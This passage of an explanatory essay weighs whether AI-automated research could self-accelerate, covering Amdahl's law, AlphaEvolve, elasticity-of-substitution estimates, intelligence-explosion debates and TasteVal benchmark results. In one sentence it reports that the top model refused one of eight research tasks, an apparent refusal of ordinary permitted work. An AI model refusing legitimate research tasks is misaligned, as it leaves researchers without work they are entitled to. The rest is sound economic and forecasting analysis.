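| Share of the cycle spent training | Speed-up if everything else is 10 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
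| 80% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Each speed-up in proposing also leaves less to gain from the next. In the top row, training takes 71% of the shortened cycle, so another tenfold speed-up in proposing will achieve much less. The searches that found Primer and Lion were at the bottom of the table from the start, because random mutation takes almost no time.

Amdahl's law limits how many cycles fit into a month, but not how much each cycle achieves. A proposer that needs 10 cycles to find what used to take 40 makes the search four times as fast, even if each cycle takes just as long. The limit also assumes a fixed length for training runs, although better algorithms might shorten them.

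### Tests that take seconds or hours

Some improvements to training can be tested without a training run. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, and a computer can test a new one by running it, checking the output and timing it. AlphaEvolve used this kind of search to find the kernel that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. According to Google DeepMind, such searches reduce the engineering time from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used program for attention by up to 32.5% and found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

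Loops that search for faster kernels turn quickly, but by Amdahl's law, speeding up a kernel can save at most the share of training time that kernel used to take. It also doesn't change what a model learns from each example. A better optimizer or architecture could change that, but testing one takes some training.

Google DeepMind also considers tests of about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible, but warns that such slow tests limit how many mutations can follow one another, unless each test runs on many machines at once. The matrix-multiplication method took 15 mutations. If each had needed a 100-hour test on one machine, the chain would have taken at least 62 days. Splitting every test perfectly across 100 machines would have cut that to 15 hours. Training runs don't split perfectly, though, because each weight update depends on the one before.

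In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve edited a program that searches for a mathematical bound, and each test took about five hours on one GPU. The results improved when each new program continued from the best solution its parent had found. Searches for image models used the same method by passing on weights, which lets a short test build on earlier ones.

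### Do better algorithms pay for more tests?

A saving of 1% is small, but it applies to every later training run that uses the kernel, including runs that test new candidates. Such savings could in principle compound, and how much depends on how many improvements the extra tests find.

If each doubling of the number of tests raises training efficiency by 3%, a laboratory that doubles its tests can run 3% more on the same compute. That increase is about a twenty-third of a doubling, so it adds about 0.13% to efficiency. The laboratory can then run another 0.13% more tests, which add less than 0.006%. The feedback raises the total gain from 3% to 3.13%, and further rounds add almost nothing.

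More generally, suppose efficiency grows in proportion to N^k, where N is the number of tests so far. In the example, k is about 0.043. If the laboratory's hardware stays the same and every gain in efficiency makes tests cheaper, the number of tests completed by time t grows like

t^(1/(1 − k))

as long as k is below 1. With k = 0.043, a search that runs ten times as long completes about 11 times as many tests instead of 10. For the feedback to sustain steady exponential growth, k must be 1, which means that each doubling of tests doubles training efficiency. Growth accelerates only if k is above 1.

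Historical growth rates suggest a much higher k than 0.043. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that experimental compute and software efficiency each grow three- to fourfold a year. If both triple, laboratories can run nine times as many tests of a given kind as the year before, while efficiency triples, which gives k = 0.5. Each doubling of tests would then raise efficiency by 41%, and a doubling of compute would eventually double efficiency, because the early gains make further tests possible. But because 0.5 is below 1, the growth rate of efficiency would fall if laboratories stopped adding compute. This rough estimate assumes that all the progress came from the tests, though some may have come from hiring more researchers.

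The calculation assumes that discoveries do not lead to further ones, though sometimes they do. The Transformer gave researchers many new parts to vary, and a discovery like that could raise the yield of later tests. But some efficiency gains don't carry over to the tests. An architecture that helps mainly in large models does little to reduce the compute needed for small tests, and a test of how an optimizer behaves over 10,000 steps still needs 10,000 steps.

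Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a more general condition that includes improvements in the researcher. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of new improvements by more than 1%, with human labour and compute held fixed. Efficiency affects that pace in two ways:

(effect of past progress on the difficulty of new ideas) + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

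When efficiency depends only on the number of tests, this condition reduces to k > 1. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate where AI research stands. They calculate that research productivity would have to rise by at least 15% for each point on the index. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that the rise has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is increasing. They also warn that a shortage of compute for experiments could weaken the effect of capability on research.

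### Can thinking replace experiments?

Whether that shortage would stop the loop depends on how well research labour, human or artificial, can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. If σ is 1 or more, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however much labour a laboratory adds. At σ = 0.5 and with compute fixed, the formula turns into Amdahl's law, with γ as the share of time spent training. If compute and labour have equal weights, the ceiling is twice the current effort at σ = 0.5, five times at 0.7 and about 30 times at 0.83.

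Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how much more compute per employee the companies used as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They found σ = 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute easily.

The answer reversed when they assumed instead that what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Compute became cheaper, but the largest runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Even so, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in this model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

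The near-frontier version also implies that more efficient training doesn't let a company run more of the experiments it needs. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a given result, the company can run twice as many of its old experiments. But its largest training run also becomes twice as effective, so an experiment that stays equally close to it in performance takes as much compute as before.

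Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the key variable in the second version. In the first version, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. That is below the threshold of 1, though the difference is within the margin of error.

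Epoch AI doubts that AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. In American manufacturing, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7, and Epoch argues that a similar value in AI research would stop the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. It adds that software libraries and coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without causing explosive progress. But it admits that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and the manufacturing figure is a weak substitute.

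The opposing side calls such an acceleration a software intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Their summary of the report notes that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster.

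Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) answers the bottleneck objection in more detail. Abundant AI researchers could learn from smaller experiments, design better ones and stop failing runs early. They could also be smarter than today's researchers, whereas economic estimates of σ cover only changes in the number of workers. Those estimates also typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so they are weak evidence about what happens when it changes by several orders of magnitude.

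Forethought also argues that near-frontier experiments cannot be essential to algorithmic progress. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet progress has not slowed as a result. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that progress would continue with fixed compute, because total compute grew greatly over the same decade. And if most past progress came from changes that help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction suggests, small experiments would miss many of the important changes.

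The essay cautiously estimates that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, which would let progress accelerate for a while before compute limited it. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 or more within a year.

Later models have not settled this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but explicitly leaves out the possibility that experimental compute becomes the bottleneck.

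### How much compute can a better researcher save?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured more directly how far good decisions can replace experimental compute. Its eight research tasks include selecting training data, pre-training language models and fine-tuning them. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on one H100 chip. Experiments run one at a time, and an attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total.

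For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task. They had no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If that attempt took 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, so this figure covers the other seven. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

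The compute budget counts only the hours when the GPU is busy, so a model gains nothing from thinking faster. The 2.3 is therefore a saving in experiment time, the part of the cycle that Amdahl's law treats as fixed. This is evidence against a simple cap in which better thinking cannot reduce the time spent on experiments.

More thinking may also help, though the evidence is weaker. Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model often predicted results and wrote down conditions for stopping an experiment. This version cost 53% more in total and was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, but the confidence interval for efficiency, 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no gain.

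A researcher that could predict every result would hardly need experiments. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the unavoidable error from random noise. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030, so prediction is improving much more slowly than experimental efficiency.

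The quality of the final results has not accelerated either. Models' final scores, measured as improvement over a deliberately weak solution, doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Diminishing returns could explain the difference. When the score rises slowly with compute, a researcher can reach a given score with much less compute and still finish only slightly higher.

The models also relied mostly on known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions. None contained a structural component absent from the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. None of the human submissions contained one either, so the tasks may not have required new ones.

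Even if the efficiency trend continues, the length of the final training run limits the speedup. If that run takes an hour and no shorter run can match its result, then even the best choice of experiments can make a 40-hour project at most 40 times as fast. At one doubling every three months, Opus 5.5's successors would reach that limit in about a year. Any further speedup would require shortening the final run.

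Real research may also be harder than the tasks, whose scoring usually took less than ten minutes and had little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the baseline, although four tasks are too few for a reliable estimate. Every experiment fitted on one chip, so the study cannot show whether AI research needs near-frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two answers depend on whether it does. Repeating the comparison with tests 10 and 100 times as large would show whether the saving persists at those scales.

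Jaffe and Sherburn nevertheless calculated what their trend would imply if it held for research at leading laboratories. In the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the chance that better research judgement alone makes progress accelerate rises from 51% to 88%. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, if AI runs the whole laboratory, progress becomes self-sustaining for most plausible values of the return to researcher quality. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.
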